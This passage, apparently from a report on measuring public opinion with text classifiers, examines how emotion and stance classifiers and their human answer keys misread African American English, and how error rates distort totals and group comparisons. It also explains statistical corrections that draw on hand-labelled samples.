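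The researchers' method of identifying AAE could also have hidden a real effect. They gave each post the most probable of four labels, whose probability could be well below 50%, whereas earlier studies usually required at least 80%. Their example of an AAE post, which ends "guess wat he got us out of that with u only DOWN", has informal spelling and no punctuation, but no clear AAE grammar. The 339 AAE posts and 20,575 SAE posts add up to the entire collection, so the SAE group apparently includes every post that the vocabulary model did not class as AAE. If many of the AAE posts contain little AAE, the test compares two kinds of informal English and would tend to find a small difference however the models handle the dialect.

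### Larger effects from simple and complex writing

The same study found much larger differences between simple and complex writing. Dubreuil and colleagues scored posts with the Flesch reading ease formula:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The researchers sorted posts from a debating website into four levels by readability score, from easy (80 or more) to very difficult (under 30), and calculated the equal opportunity difference between each level and the rest. For posts against marijuana, the difference for the easiest level reached −0.4 with Mistral, meaning that the model correctly identified opposition about 40 percentage points less often in the easiest posts than in the rest. FLAN-T5-large and GPT-3.5 also tended to associate simple writing with support for marijuana and complex writing with opposition.

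A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The collection has 626 posts about marijuana, 29% of them opposed. If easy posts are as common among these as in the debates generally, about 19 are both easy and opposed. With so few posts, the standard error is about 0.11, and the gap of −0.4 is more than three times as large. But this gap is the most extreme of many results, so the true gap is probably smaller.

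The results on the other topics don't suggest one shared stereotype. Mistral, FLAN-T5-large and GPT-3.5 associated complex writing with support for Barack Obama, while Falcon associated it with opposition to him. GPT-3.5 and Llama associated complex writing with opposition to gay rights. The differences on abortion were close to zero. Simple posts may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the writer. For example, a post may be a short joke that never states a position.

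These results matter for dialect if models treat informal writing as a sign of education or class, but the Flesch formula is a poor measure of informality on social media because it relies on punctuation to count sentences. The AAE post quoted above has 31 words and no full stop, so it scores about 53, which counts as difficult. If the same words were split into four sentences, they would score about 76, one level easier. An analyst therefore can't assume that posts in AAE fall into the "simple" group and are subject to the same errors.

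### What has changed since these models

The five models in the stance test date from 2022 to early 2024, and the four open ones have at most eight billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the test doesn't establish how they would label the same posts. Better comprehension should help when a post states a position, because the model has to guess less. But the German results suggest that more capable models may also form stronger associations with a dialect, which could still affect how they label posts that leave the position unclear.

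The instructions matter for those posts too. Like the invented tool at the start of this section, the prompt in the stance test offered no "neutral" or "unclear" answer, so a model that followed it had to take a side. Llama's many invalid answers made it look unreliable, but declining to choose is sometimes correct. If analysts allow "unclear", the model has less reason to choose a side based on assumptions about the writer, and they can check whether it answers "unclear" more often for posts in AAE.

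## Whose reading counts as correct

Accuracy is the share of a program's labels that match an answer key, usually written by people. If those people misread a dialect, a program that makes the same mistakes gets a high score. The result of any test of opinion software on African American English (AAE) therefore depends on who labelled the posts.

### How a misreading becomes the right answer

Suppose developers collect 100 posts in African American English, 30 of which are friendly teasing, such as "you a fool for that". Labellers who don't speak the dialect mark all 30 as angry and label the other 70 correctly. The developers then score two programs against these labels. Program A matches every label and scores 100%. Program B classifies every post as its writer meant it and scores 70%, so the developers release program A. Adding more labels from the same people would only make a program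 better at copying them.

Dorn and colleagues cite work showing that African American speakers often say "You're a fool" playfully, though white audiences may take it as an insult.

Labellers' beliefs about the writer also affect their labels. Sap and colleagues' 2019 study of hate speech data, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises, found that labellers were significantly less likely to call the same tweets offensive if they had been told the tweets' likely dialect. A later study by Sap's group found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

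Language models now do some of this labelling. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated texts in AAE as more likely to express anger than texts in SAE. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them, and on average it was about a fifth as large as the gap in their ratings of professional tone. A classifier trained on these labels could learn the same difference, and a test that used the same labels as its answer key would not reveal it.

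### Emotions judged by speakers of the dialect

Dorn and colleagues treated AAE speakers' labels as correct for tweets in AAE. They drew 875 tweets, about half with high dialect density, from 2.7 million posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. Twelve people, including four of the researchers, shared the labelling, rating each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong.

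Three of the twelve annotators were African American and fluent in AAE (the ingroup annotators), and nine did not speak it. The researchers counted only the ingroup annotators' labels for the 406 dense tweets and everyone's labels for the rest. They call the results "silver" labels, instead of the usual "gold", because a few people can't represent a whole community.

The researchers tested seven systems. Three of them (a word list and small versions of DeepSeek and Llama) did badly on all tweets, with average F-scores of 0.20 or less. The table shows the other four. SpanEmo and RoBERTa-GoEmotions are trained emotion classifiers. Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on folk tales, oral histories and community publications.

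| System | Average F-score | False positive rate for anger, all labelled tweets (%) | Rate on AAE divided by rate on other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 0.56 | 11 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa-GoEmotions | 0.46 | 15 | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 0.45 | 37 | 2.3 |

SpanEmo found anger in 60% of the AAE-dense tweets that AAE speakers had judged free of it, while its false positive rate on other tweets was 25%. GPT-4o-mini's rates work out at roughly 21% and 7%, which is a larger relative increase but far fewer errors. Every system in the table except SpanEmo also wrongly detected disgust 2.3 to 2.9 times as often in AAE as in other tweets.

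The models made the opposite error on joy. GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often in AAE as in other tweets, Latimer 3.5 times and SpanEmo 1.8 times. But GPT-4o-mini missed only 9% of joyful tweets overall, which suggests rates of roughly 15% in AAE and 4% in other tweets. The fourfold ratio is imprecise because it rests on about 25 missed tweets, and the model still detected most of the joy in AAE.

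Latimer's extra training seems to have helped slightly. Its ratio for false disgust was 2.3, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 2.9, but its ratio for anger was nearly as high.

### Why the average scores looked fair

A developer who checked only average scores would have missed all this. GPT-4o-mini's average precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was 0.55 on all the labelled tweets and 0.57 on the dense ones, and its average sensitivity was 0.70 and 0.69, respectively. SpanEmo's average precision was 0.33 on all the labelled tweets and 0.35 on the dense ones, and its average sensitivity was 0.82 and 0.79.

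Averaging over emotions hides errors that go in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger more often in AAE tweets, but wrongly detected joy 1.6 times as often in the others.

Precision also depends on how common an emotion is. Working back from SpanEmo's published rates suggests that the AAE speakers found anger in about 45% of the dense tweets, while only about 12% of the other tweets had an anger label. Assume that SpanEmo detects 91% of angry tweets in both groups, which is its overall sensitivity:

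- In 100 dense tweets, it finds 41 of the 45 angry ones and wrongly flags 33 of the other 55. Its precision is 41/74, or 55%.
- In 100 other tweets, it finds 11 of the 12 angry ones and wrongly flags 22 of the other 88. Its precision is 11/33, or 33%.

SpanEmo's anger labels are therefore correct more often on AAE tweets, even though the model is more than twice as likely to label a calm tweet angry when it is written in AAE.

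Overall scores can also hide differences in the errors that systems make. In the Arabic study *What Majority Labels Hide*, GPT-5.6 Terra had an F-score of 0.80 for detecting sexism and a fine-tuned Arabic classifier had 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty, while the classifier missed implicit sexism.

Dorn and colleagues also tried three kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with three labelled examples, and instructions with the same examples and step-by-step explanations of them. AAE-speaking researchers wrote the explanations for tweets that their colleagues had misunderstood. Average F-scores changed by about one point at most, and the explanations lowered them slightly. But these results show that an average F-score can hide a difference between dialects, so the explanations may still have affected how often the models detected anger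 in AAE.

### Closer to outsiders, with one complication

The researchers also treated each model as another annotator and measured how well its labels agreed with people's. For joy, anger and disgust, the four stronger models' labels usually agreed more with those of the nine people who didn't speak AAE than with those of the ingroup annotators. For love, they agreed more with the ingroup annotators' labels.

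This fits the idea that models learn an outsider's reading of AAE. However, the ingroup annotators reported more of every emotion than the outsiders did, including anger, in both sets of tweets, except that outsiders reported disgust more often in dense tweets. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed about which tweets were angry, and the models' false anger can't come from a general tendency among these outsiders to see too much anger.

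The models were trained earlier, so they did not learn from these twelve people either. Agreement with outsiders shows whose judgements a model's labels resemble, but not where the model learned to label that way.

### Does swearing explain the anger?

To find out which features of AAE went with which labels, Dorn and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for each emotion and each annotator or model. In its standard form, the regression is

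label = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × feature<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub> × feature<sub>2</sub> + … + error

Each coefficient *β* is the change in the label when a feature's score goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay the same. The researchers then averaged the sizes of the statistically significant coefficients across emotions.

Dorn and colleagues conclude that profanity influences models and outsiders more than it does AAE speakers. For the n-word, the average was 0.17 for ingroup annotators, 0.20 for models and 0.29 for outsiders. For "ass" in phrases like "I divorced his ass", it was 0.17 for ingroup annotators, 0.24 for models and 0.21 for outsiders. The feature that mattered most to ingroup annotators was a non-profane one, "done" for a completed action, with an average of 0.29.

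The evidence for this is stronger for some models than for others. Together, the features explained 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels and 26% in the outsiders', but only 17% in GPT-4o-mini's, less than the 20% in the ingroup annotators'. Averaging only the significant coefficients can also make a feature look more influential than it is.

The conclusion also seems to conflict with Resende and colleagues' finding that removing texts with swear words did not significantly change their results.

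Both findings could be correct, because they concern different questions. Dorn and colleagues asked whether profane features are associated with particular labels, while Resende and colleagues asked whether a bias remains without swearing. A program that reacts both to swear words and to spellings such as "neva" would produce both results.

If swearing mattered much, though, removing it should have reduced the bias that Resende and colleagues measured. Differences between the studies may explain why it didn't. Resende and colleagues tested sentiment and toxicity tools, not emotion models, and most of their texts were film reviews and interviews, which probably contained less swearing than tweets. They also measured dialect with a dictionary of expressions, whereas Dorn and colleagues' density score counts the n-word and "ass" as features of AAE, so using those words raises a tweet's score.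 Comparing how often models wrongly detect anger in dense tweets with and without swearing would help separate the effect of dialect from that of swearing.

Other studies suggest that swearing and dialect both affect how classifiers label tweets. Groenwold and colleagues told their translators to keep any explicit language that was not specific to AAE, so most swear words should appear in both versions of a tweet. DistilBERT still labelled more of the AAE endings as negative. The translators did replace the n-word, which may account for part of that gap. In Harris and colleagues' hate speech study, swearing also explained only some of the flags on AAE tweets.

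Labellers in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) rated vulgar tweets as more offensive than tweets in African American English (AAE), but rated the AAE tweets as slightly more racist. The difference in racism ratings was significant only among white or liberal labellers.

### How much depends on three annotators

The 35-point gap in SpanEmo's rate of false anger is too large to be explained by chance in which tweets the researchers sampled. Its standard error is about four points if about 220 of the dense tweets were not angry, as the earlier estimate implies. It is less certain that three people's judgements represent those of AAE speakers in general.

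One annotator's label set the correct answer for 24% of the dense tweets, but that alone couldn't produce the result for anger. Even if about 53 of the 220 calm tweets had only one label, and SpanEmo was right to call all 53 angry, its false positive rate on the remaining dense tweets would still be about 47%, compared with 25% on tweets outside the dense group. The ingroup annotators also agreed well on anger, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the outsiders reached 0.50.

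The labels for sadness are less reliable than those for anger. In 26 dense tweets, one ingroup annotator saw no sadness and another saw strong sadness, and the researchers counted the emotion as present. The same happened with anger only four times. SpanEmo missed sadness 3.1 times as often in AAE, but AAE speakers themselves may have disagreed about some of the tweets it missed.

A further problem is that different people labelled the two sets of tweets. The key for the dense tweets came from three ingroup annotators, while the key for the others came from all twelve, averaging 3.4 labels per tweet. A difference between the sets could therefore come from the labellers instead of the dialect. *Who and What?* (2026) describes a similar problem. Hindu annotators appeared to find texts with many non-standard words less hateful, but more of them happened to receive those texts, which they tended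 to judge not hateful.

Ingroup annotators reported more emotion in general, so scoring a model against only their labels should produce fewer false positives and more misses. The difference in labellers therefore probably doesn't explain the extra anger in AAE, but it may exaggerate how much joy the model misses. Scoring every tweet against ingroup labels alone would avoid the problem.

SpanEmo's error rates also depend on the cut-off. It gives each emotion a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted an emotion as present at 0.05 or above. This low cut-off helps to explain why SpanEmo wrongly labelled even a quarter of the non-AAE tweets as angry. A higher one would reduce both the 25% and the 60%, and the gap between them might grow or shrink. The cut-off doesn't explain the overall pattern, though, because the highest ratios came from GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, which return labels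 directly, without a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 is also less extreme for RoBERTa-GoEmotions, which divides its score among more than 20 emotions.

### Predicted anger and neighbourhood

Dorn and colleagues also matched the tweets to 272 Los Angeles neighbourhoods. They left GPT-4o-mini and Latimer out of this analysis because they had run them on only 2,500 tweets to save money. The more African American residents a neighbourhood had, the more anger the other models tended to find there (a median correlation of 0.27) and the less joy (−0.10). For white residents, the correlations were −0.51 with anger and 0.27 with joy.

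A correlation of 0.27 means that the share of African American residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger. The correlation alone does not show any error, because nobody labelled tweets neighbourhood by neighbourhood and people in some areas may really have posted more angry tweets. The ingroup annotators also seem to have found more anger in dense tweets, which are more common in neighbourhoods with more African American residents.

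Some of the correlation is probably still error, since false positive rates of 25% and 60% would inflate the anger count more where people write more AAE. But AAE is unlikely to explain all of it. Predicted anger correlated more strongly with the share of white residents than with the share of African American residents, which suggests that the models also predicted more anger in neighbourhoods where most people were neither white nor Black. The researchers did not study Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican American communities, but they suggest it as a natural next step.

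### Do Arabic speakers read their own dialect better?

Studies of Arabic can test the effect of dialect familiarity more directly, because speakers of one dialect often label texts in another. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) had 22 native Arabic speakers label 1,400 texts as sarcastic or not, with five labels per text. They then checked these labels against those supplied by the texts' writers. The table gives F-scores for detecting sarcasm.

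| Annotators' own dialect | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | North African texts | Standard Arabic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| North African | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators generally do better on their own dialect or one they know, and they recommend using native speakers. The table supports this conclusion only weakly. It makes sense to compare scores within a column, because the F-score is affected by how common sarcasm is, and 39% of the North African texts were sarcastic but only 3% of those in Standard Arabic. No group was clearly best on its own dialect. Levantine speakers did better than Egyptians on Egyptian texts and matched North Africans on North African ones. The Gulf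 column has a large gap, but it includes only ten sarcastic texts and one annotator from the Gulf.

When asked to name the dialect of each text, Egyptian speakers labelled more than half of the texts in every other variety as Egyptian. People don't always notice that a text is in an unfamiliar dialect, so telling annotators to skip such texts may not work.

In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) scored texts from 0 (Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), using existing datasets in which texts had been randomly assigned to annotators who spoke different dialects. In 8 of the 12 datasets on tasks such as sentiment, sarcasm and stance, annotators agreed less often as the texts became more dialectal.

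The drop was most consistent for labels such as "neutral" and "not offensive". Keleg and colleagues suggest that annotators have to understand a whole text to label it "not offensive", but can label it offensive after recognising a single insult. If outsiders read AAE the same way, they might mark a tweet as angry because of a swear word, without understanding the rest.

These results are limited because Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so the more dialectal texts may have been harder for everyone. They also point out that annotators can agree on a wrong label. They recommend sending strongly dialectal texts to native speakers of the dialect and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest, which would make better use of annotators who are hard to find.

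### When speakers of a dialect disagree

Members of a community often read its posts differently, although using ingroup annotators assumes that they read them in much the same way. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, three native speakers labelled each Arabic comment. All three were born and still lived in the country whose dialect they labelled, yet they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33.2% of the comments sexist and another 55.3%, while the three Egyptians were within four percentage points of each other. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, since all nine annotators labelled at least 95% of the clear test cases correctly.

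Disagreement was much greater over slurs. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the communities targeted by three slurs to label 100 posts containing each one. For the n-word, the six annotators' overall agreement was 0.06, close to random, and their agreement on whether a use was derogatory was only 0.19. In one post about another of the slurs, one annotator took the phrase "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought the post made no sense. Two of the researchers, Chance and Chang, also worked on the Los Angeles study, which relied on ingroup labels.

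These results are a good reason not to treat three people's labels as representing a whole community, but they don't make outsiders' labels any better. In Los Angeles, outsiders agreed with each other less about anger than AAE speakers did. The posts selected for the slur study were also unusually hard cases, with no information about the writer or the conversation. Its annotators were recruited through networks for AI researchers, and some spoke English as a second language. They belonged to the targeted communities but did not have to speak AAE.

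A program's scores can also match one reading of a post more closely than another when people disagree. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether each post should be reported as hate speech, first if its writer belonged to the targeted group and then if not. They compared the share who said yes in each case with the post's score from Perspective API. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the writer was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective's scores were therefore closer to the answers annotators gave when they assumed the writer was not Black, an assumption that would be wrong for many posts in AAE.

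Analysts can keep each annotator's labels instead of reducing them to one answer. Suppose three AAE speakers label 30%, 38% and 45% of a set of posts as angry, and a program labels 70% as angry. The speakers disagree, but the program's figure is well above all of theirs. If the program instead labeled 40% as angry, its total would be within their range, though it might still have labeled the wrong posts.

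Training a program on annotators' disagreement is harder. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, classifiers trained on the split between annotators matched people better on disputed comments but worse on comments where everyone agreed. They also couldn't reliably predict which comments people would dispute, so an analyst couldn't count on them to pick out the posts that most need a human reader.

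## From errors on single posts to errors in totals

The error that wrong labels cause in a published percentage, such as the share of posts about the bus service that are angry, can be calculated with a short formula.

### The measured share

A program finds some of the angry posts, at a rate given by its sensitivity, and mislabels some of the calm ones, at its false positive rate. The measured share is the sum of the two:

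measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Suppose a program detects angry posts with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If 20 of 100 posts are angry, on average it finds 16 of them and mislabels 4 of the 80 calm posts as angry. Its estimate of 20% is correct, although it has mislabelled eight posts. If 50 of the 100 are angry, on average it finds 40 and mislabels 2.5 calm posts as angry, which gives an estimate of 42.5%.

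The errors cancel at only one true share:

false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

This program's errors cancel when 0.05/0.25, or 20%, of posts are angry. It overestimates anger when the true share is lower and underestimates it when the share is higher. A city that checks the program against a survey in a quiet month therefore can't assume it will be accurate after a fare rise. If the false positive rate for posts in AAE is 0.20, the errors in those posts cancel at 50%. The program can then be accurate for one group and wrong for the other even when both are equally angry.

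False positives matter most when the thing measured is rare. Pinterest uses the formula to check its daily estimates of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). If the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured share almost twice the true one. The same would happen with rare opinions. If 1% of posts in each of two dialects threaten a politician, false positive rates of 1% and 3% would make the second group look about twice as threatening as the first.

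### Two equally angry groups

In the Los Angeles study, SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger was 60% on AAE-dense tweets and 25% on other tweets. Suppose that 20% of the posts in each group are angry and that sensitivity is 0.8 for both. The measured shares are

other posts: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 36%

AAE posts: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 64%

The software has created a 28-point gap between two equally angry groups. The gap would be the same at any sensitivity, as long as the sensitivity was equal for both groups. With false positive rates of roughly 7% and 21%, GPT-4o-mini would report 22% and 33%, a gap of 11 points.

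The assumption of equal anger isolates the software's effect. In the labelled Los Angeles tweets, the annotators seem to have found a gap in anger of about 33 points, which SpanEmo would report as about 41. It would then exaggerate the gap by about 8 points, much less than the 28 points under equal anger.

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards from the measured share:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

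This correction gives 20% for both groups (0.11/0.55 for the other posts and 0.04/0.20 for the AAE posts). But developers often publish a single false positive rate for all posts. If they had tested equal numbers of calm posts from each group, that rate would be 42.5%, and the correction would give about 57% for AAE posts and −17% for the others.

| | Other posts (%) | AAE posts (%) | Gap (points) | Total, if the groups are the same size (%) |
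|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Measured share | 36 | 64 | 28 | 50 |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Corrected with one pooled rate | −17.3 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 20 |

The pooled correction gets the total exactly right but makes the gap far worse. A negative share is impossible, so it should alert the analyst to a mistake. But some procedures replace negative results with zero, as *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) does for disease rates, and a reader who saw 0% and 57% would have less reason to suspect one.

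The same thing happens with real text. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) compared a classifier's counts of appeals to values such as security or achievement with expert labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Correcting the counts with pooled error rates made the differences between manifestos and news 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. For concern for others, a true difference of 10.2 points became 30.4. Among sentences that did not express this value, the classifier wrongly detected it in 8.1% of those from manifestos but only 2.8% of those from news.

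### When the filter drops posts

Omitting posts usually distorts a total less. Suppose 20% of the posts about a policy are in AAE, and 70% of those favour it, compared with 40% of the rest. True support is then 46%. Among the shortest tweets, Twitter's 2013 language filter retained 54.0% of AA-aligned tweets and 73.7% of white-aligned ones. At those rates, a sample of 1,000 posts would keep 108 of its 200 AAE posts and about 590 of the other 800. The AAE share would fall from 20% to 15.5%, and measured support would fall to 44.6%.

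The loss is 1.4 points, which is the fall in the AAE share (4.5 points) multiplied by the difference in opinion between the groups (0.3). Even if every AAE post favoured the policy and every other post opposed it, the total would fall by only 4.5 points, so a filter like this would change the outcome only when opinion was closely divided.

If the filter drops posts at random within each group, a comparison of the groups' percentages is also unaffected, and the analyst still finds 70% and 40%. But the number of supportive AAE posts falls from 140 to about 76, so a dashboard that ranks complaints by number of posts would rank those made mainly in AAE lower. An analyst who knows the retention rates can restore the 46% by counting each surviving AAE post 1.85 times (1/0.540) and each other surviving post 1.36 times (1/0.737). This works only if the lost posts expressed much the same opinions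 as the ones that survived.

### Sound totals and wrong comparisons

Errors on a small group's posts have little effect on a national figure. If 10% of posts are in AAE and GPT-4o-mini labels them with the error rates above, the national estimate is 22.7% anger when the true figure is 20%. An official who compared that estimate with a good survey would probably be satisfied. But breaking the estimate down by dialect would show the 11-point gap, and the official would be more likely to believe it because the national total was close to the survey's.

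Yeste and Rosso's results show that an accurate overall total can include large errors for individual languages. With the default cut-off, their classifier found 39% too few mentions of values, and with the cut-off that gave the best benchmark score, it found 28% too many. They then set the cut-offs so that the classifier labelled each value as often as experts had in a separate sample. This brought the overall total within 1% of the correct figure, but the totals for individual languages were still wrong by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%. A different team had labelled the texts in each language, so some of those errors may reflect differences in how the teams labelled.

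Differences between the languages also shrank by about 40%. Shrinkage is what the formula predicts when a program makes errors at the same rates in both groups:

measured difference = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference

A program with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.25 for everyone measures a true difference of 20 points as 11. A program with equal error rates for two dialects will likewise understate real differences of opinion between their writers. If the error rates are unequal, the program can exaggerate or hide real differences, or show differences that don't exist. In Yeste and Rosso's data, the differences between manifestos and news kept roughly their true size only because the two kinds of error cancelled out.

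### When trends survive

The same multiplication applies to change over time. If the error rates and the mix of writers stay constant, the measured share moves in the right direction but too little. If anger rose from 20% to 30% in both groups of the SpanEmo example, the measured share would rise from 36% to 41.5% for the other posts but only from 64% to 66% for AAE posts. The program would therefore greatly overstate the amount of anger in AAE posts while missing most of the increase.

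A change in who is posting can create a false trend. If AAE posts grow from 10% to 30% of the total and nobody's mood changes, SpanEmo's measured anger rises from 38.8% to 44.4%. This could happen when a news story draws more AAE speakers into a conversation.

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, measured the possible size of such effects for gender. They used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag their own posts with a mood, and found that classifiers made more errors on men's posts. They then calculated how far detected emotion would differ between women and men who felt the same:

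(1 − *e*) / (1 − (*e* + *Δ*)) − 1

Here *e* is the error rate for women and *e* + *Δ* the rate for men. For example, error rates of 20% and 30% would give 14%. The result was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood, with a maximum of about 50%. For comparison, the researchers cite a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a Spanish prime minister. But the formula compares an all-female group with an all-male one, so an ordinary shift in the proportions of women and men would have a smaller effect. It also leaves out false positives, which cause most of the error in the anger example.

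Replacing the software also changes the error rates. When Pinterest's figures move suddenly, its staff relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real. A city could similarly run the old and new versions of a tool on the same month's posts and check the difference separately for posts in AAE.

### Correcting a total with hand-labelled posts

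Analysts can use a sample of posts labelled by people to estimate the software's errors and remove them from the total. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) studied this kind of correction for regressions, which relate a label to characteristics such as the writer's neighbourhood or dialect. In the SpanEmo example, a simple regression would estimate that writing in AAE raises the probability of anger by 28 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

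TeBlunthuis and colleagues used 448,000 comments from news sites for their demonstration. Perspective API's toxicity labels matched human labels 92% of the time, but Perspective was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. A regression using Perspective's labels showed a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity, while the human labels showed none. They also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found that 85% reported measures such as precision, but only one corrected its results for classification errors.

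Their own correction fits two models at the same time. One relates the true label to the characteristics of interest, and the other describes how the software's label depends on the true label and those characteristics. For a post without a human label, the method weights both possible labels by their probability. In simulations with a classifier that was 73% accurate and made more errors in some groups than others, this was the only correction tested that removed the bias. It works only if the second model is right, so an analyst who left dialect out of that model would make much the same mistake as one who used a pooled error rate.

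Newer methods avoid modelling the errors and measure their average effect directly. The simplest version of prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, is

corrected share = software's share in all posts + (human share − software's share in the labelled sample)

Suppose SpanEmo labels 64% of all AAE posts angry. In a random sample of 200 of these posts, AAE speakers label 20% angry and SpanEmo again labels 64%. Adding the difference between the two sample figures to SpanEmo's overall share gives a corrected share of 64 + (20 − 64), or 20%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the software is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

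In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present a related method that extends this to regressions and uneven samples. They divide each hand-labelled post's correction by the probability that the post was chosen for labelling, so an analyst can label one in ten AAE posts and one in a hundred of the rest without distorting the total. In one of their simulations, the software was 90% accurate, yet uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

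### How much labelling it takes

Inaccurate software labels make the correction noisy, so newer versions of the method give them less weight. The best weight depends on how closely the software's labels correlate with the human ones. In the SpanEmo example, the correlation is 0.46 for the other posts and 0.17 for AAE posts. If there are many unlabelled posts, adding the software's labels to 200 hand labels provides as much information as about 53 extra hand labels for the other posts, but only about 6 for AAE posts. The correction removes the bias from both groups' estimates, but nearly all the information about AAE posts then comes from the hand labels.

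Labelling a few hundred posts by hand and ignoring the software may therefore work just as well. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that corrections made false discoveries rarer but could raise the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points, compared with combining model and human labels. Using only a moderate sample of human labels kept false discoveries low and missed fewer real effects. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also advise researchers to try hand labels first.

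Yeste and Rosso corrected the classifier's counts for each language using about 58 labelled documents in that language. They then detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% from the uncorrected counts. About 20 documents per language were enough to improve on the uncorrected counts for these differences, but six were too few. Each document had nearly 30 sentences, so the equivalent of 20 documents is probably several hundred short social media posts per group.

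### Where corrections fail

Dividing by the gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate magnifies any mistake in those rates. For AAE posts in the SpanEmo example, the gap is only 0.2. If the analyst puts the false positive rate at 57% instead of 60%, the corrected share of angry posts is 30%, and at 63% it is 6%. A test on 220 calm posts would typically produce an error of about three points. For the other posts, errors of the same size give a corrected share between 15% and 24%. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to start correcting when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For AAE posts, SpanEmo's false positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured share, so these posts need the correction most, although it is least reliable for them.

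Error rates from someone else's test can't replace rates measured on a city's own data. The Los Angeles rates describe tweets from 2010 to 2014 at one cut-off, and a city that applied them to this year's comments could easily make its figures less accurate.

Correcting each group separately also requires knowing which posts belong to it. Suppose that only 70% of the posts classed as AAE really are AAE, along with 10% of the posts classed as something else. SpanEmo's false 28-point gap would then appear as 17 points, because each set contains posts from the other group. Random mistakes in classifying dialect therefore make the software look fairer than it is. Mistakes related to the outcome can instead exaggerate the gap. For example, a dialect score that treats swearing as a sign of AAE will class some angry SAE posts as AAE, which would make the gap look larger. *Observing Context Improves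 Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes a similar bias in estimates of racial gaps that rely on inferred race.

Every correction moves the total towards the judgement of whoever labelled the sample. If people who don't speak AAE label 35% of the AAE posts angry, the corrected share is 35%, and labelling more posts only makes the analyst more confident in that figure. In simulations, *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) found that existing corrections stayed biased when human labels contained errors, even as the software became more accurate.

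Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a second layer of correction. Ordinary annotators label the sample, an expert reviews a randomly chosen part of it, and the expert's labels correct the annotators', which then correct the software's. In their experiments, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative. The method treats the expert's labels as the truth, so for AAE the expert would need to be a fluent speaker. If the expert misread the dialect, the misreading would carry over into the total.

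*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does without trusted labels by combining several imperfect ones for each text. It assumes that their errors are independent once the true label and other recorded characteristics are known. Dialect is likely to break that assumption. If three models all misread "you a fool for that" as an insult, their agreement would look like evidence that the post is angry.

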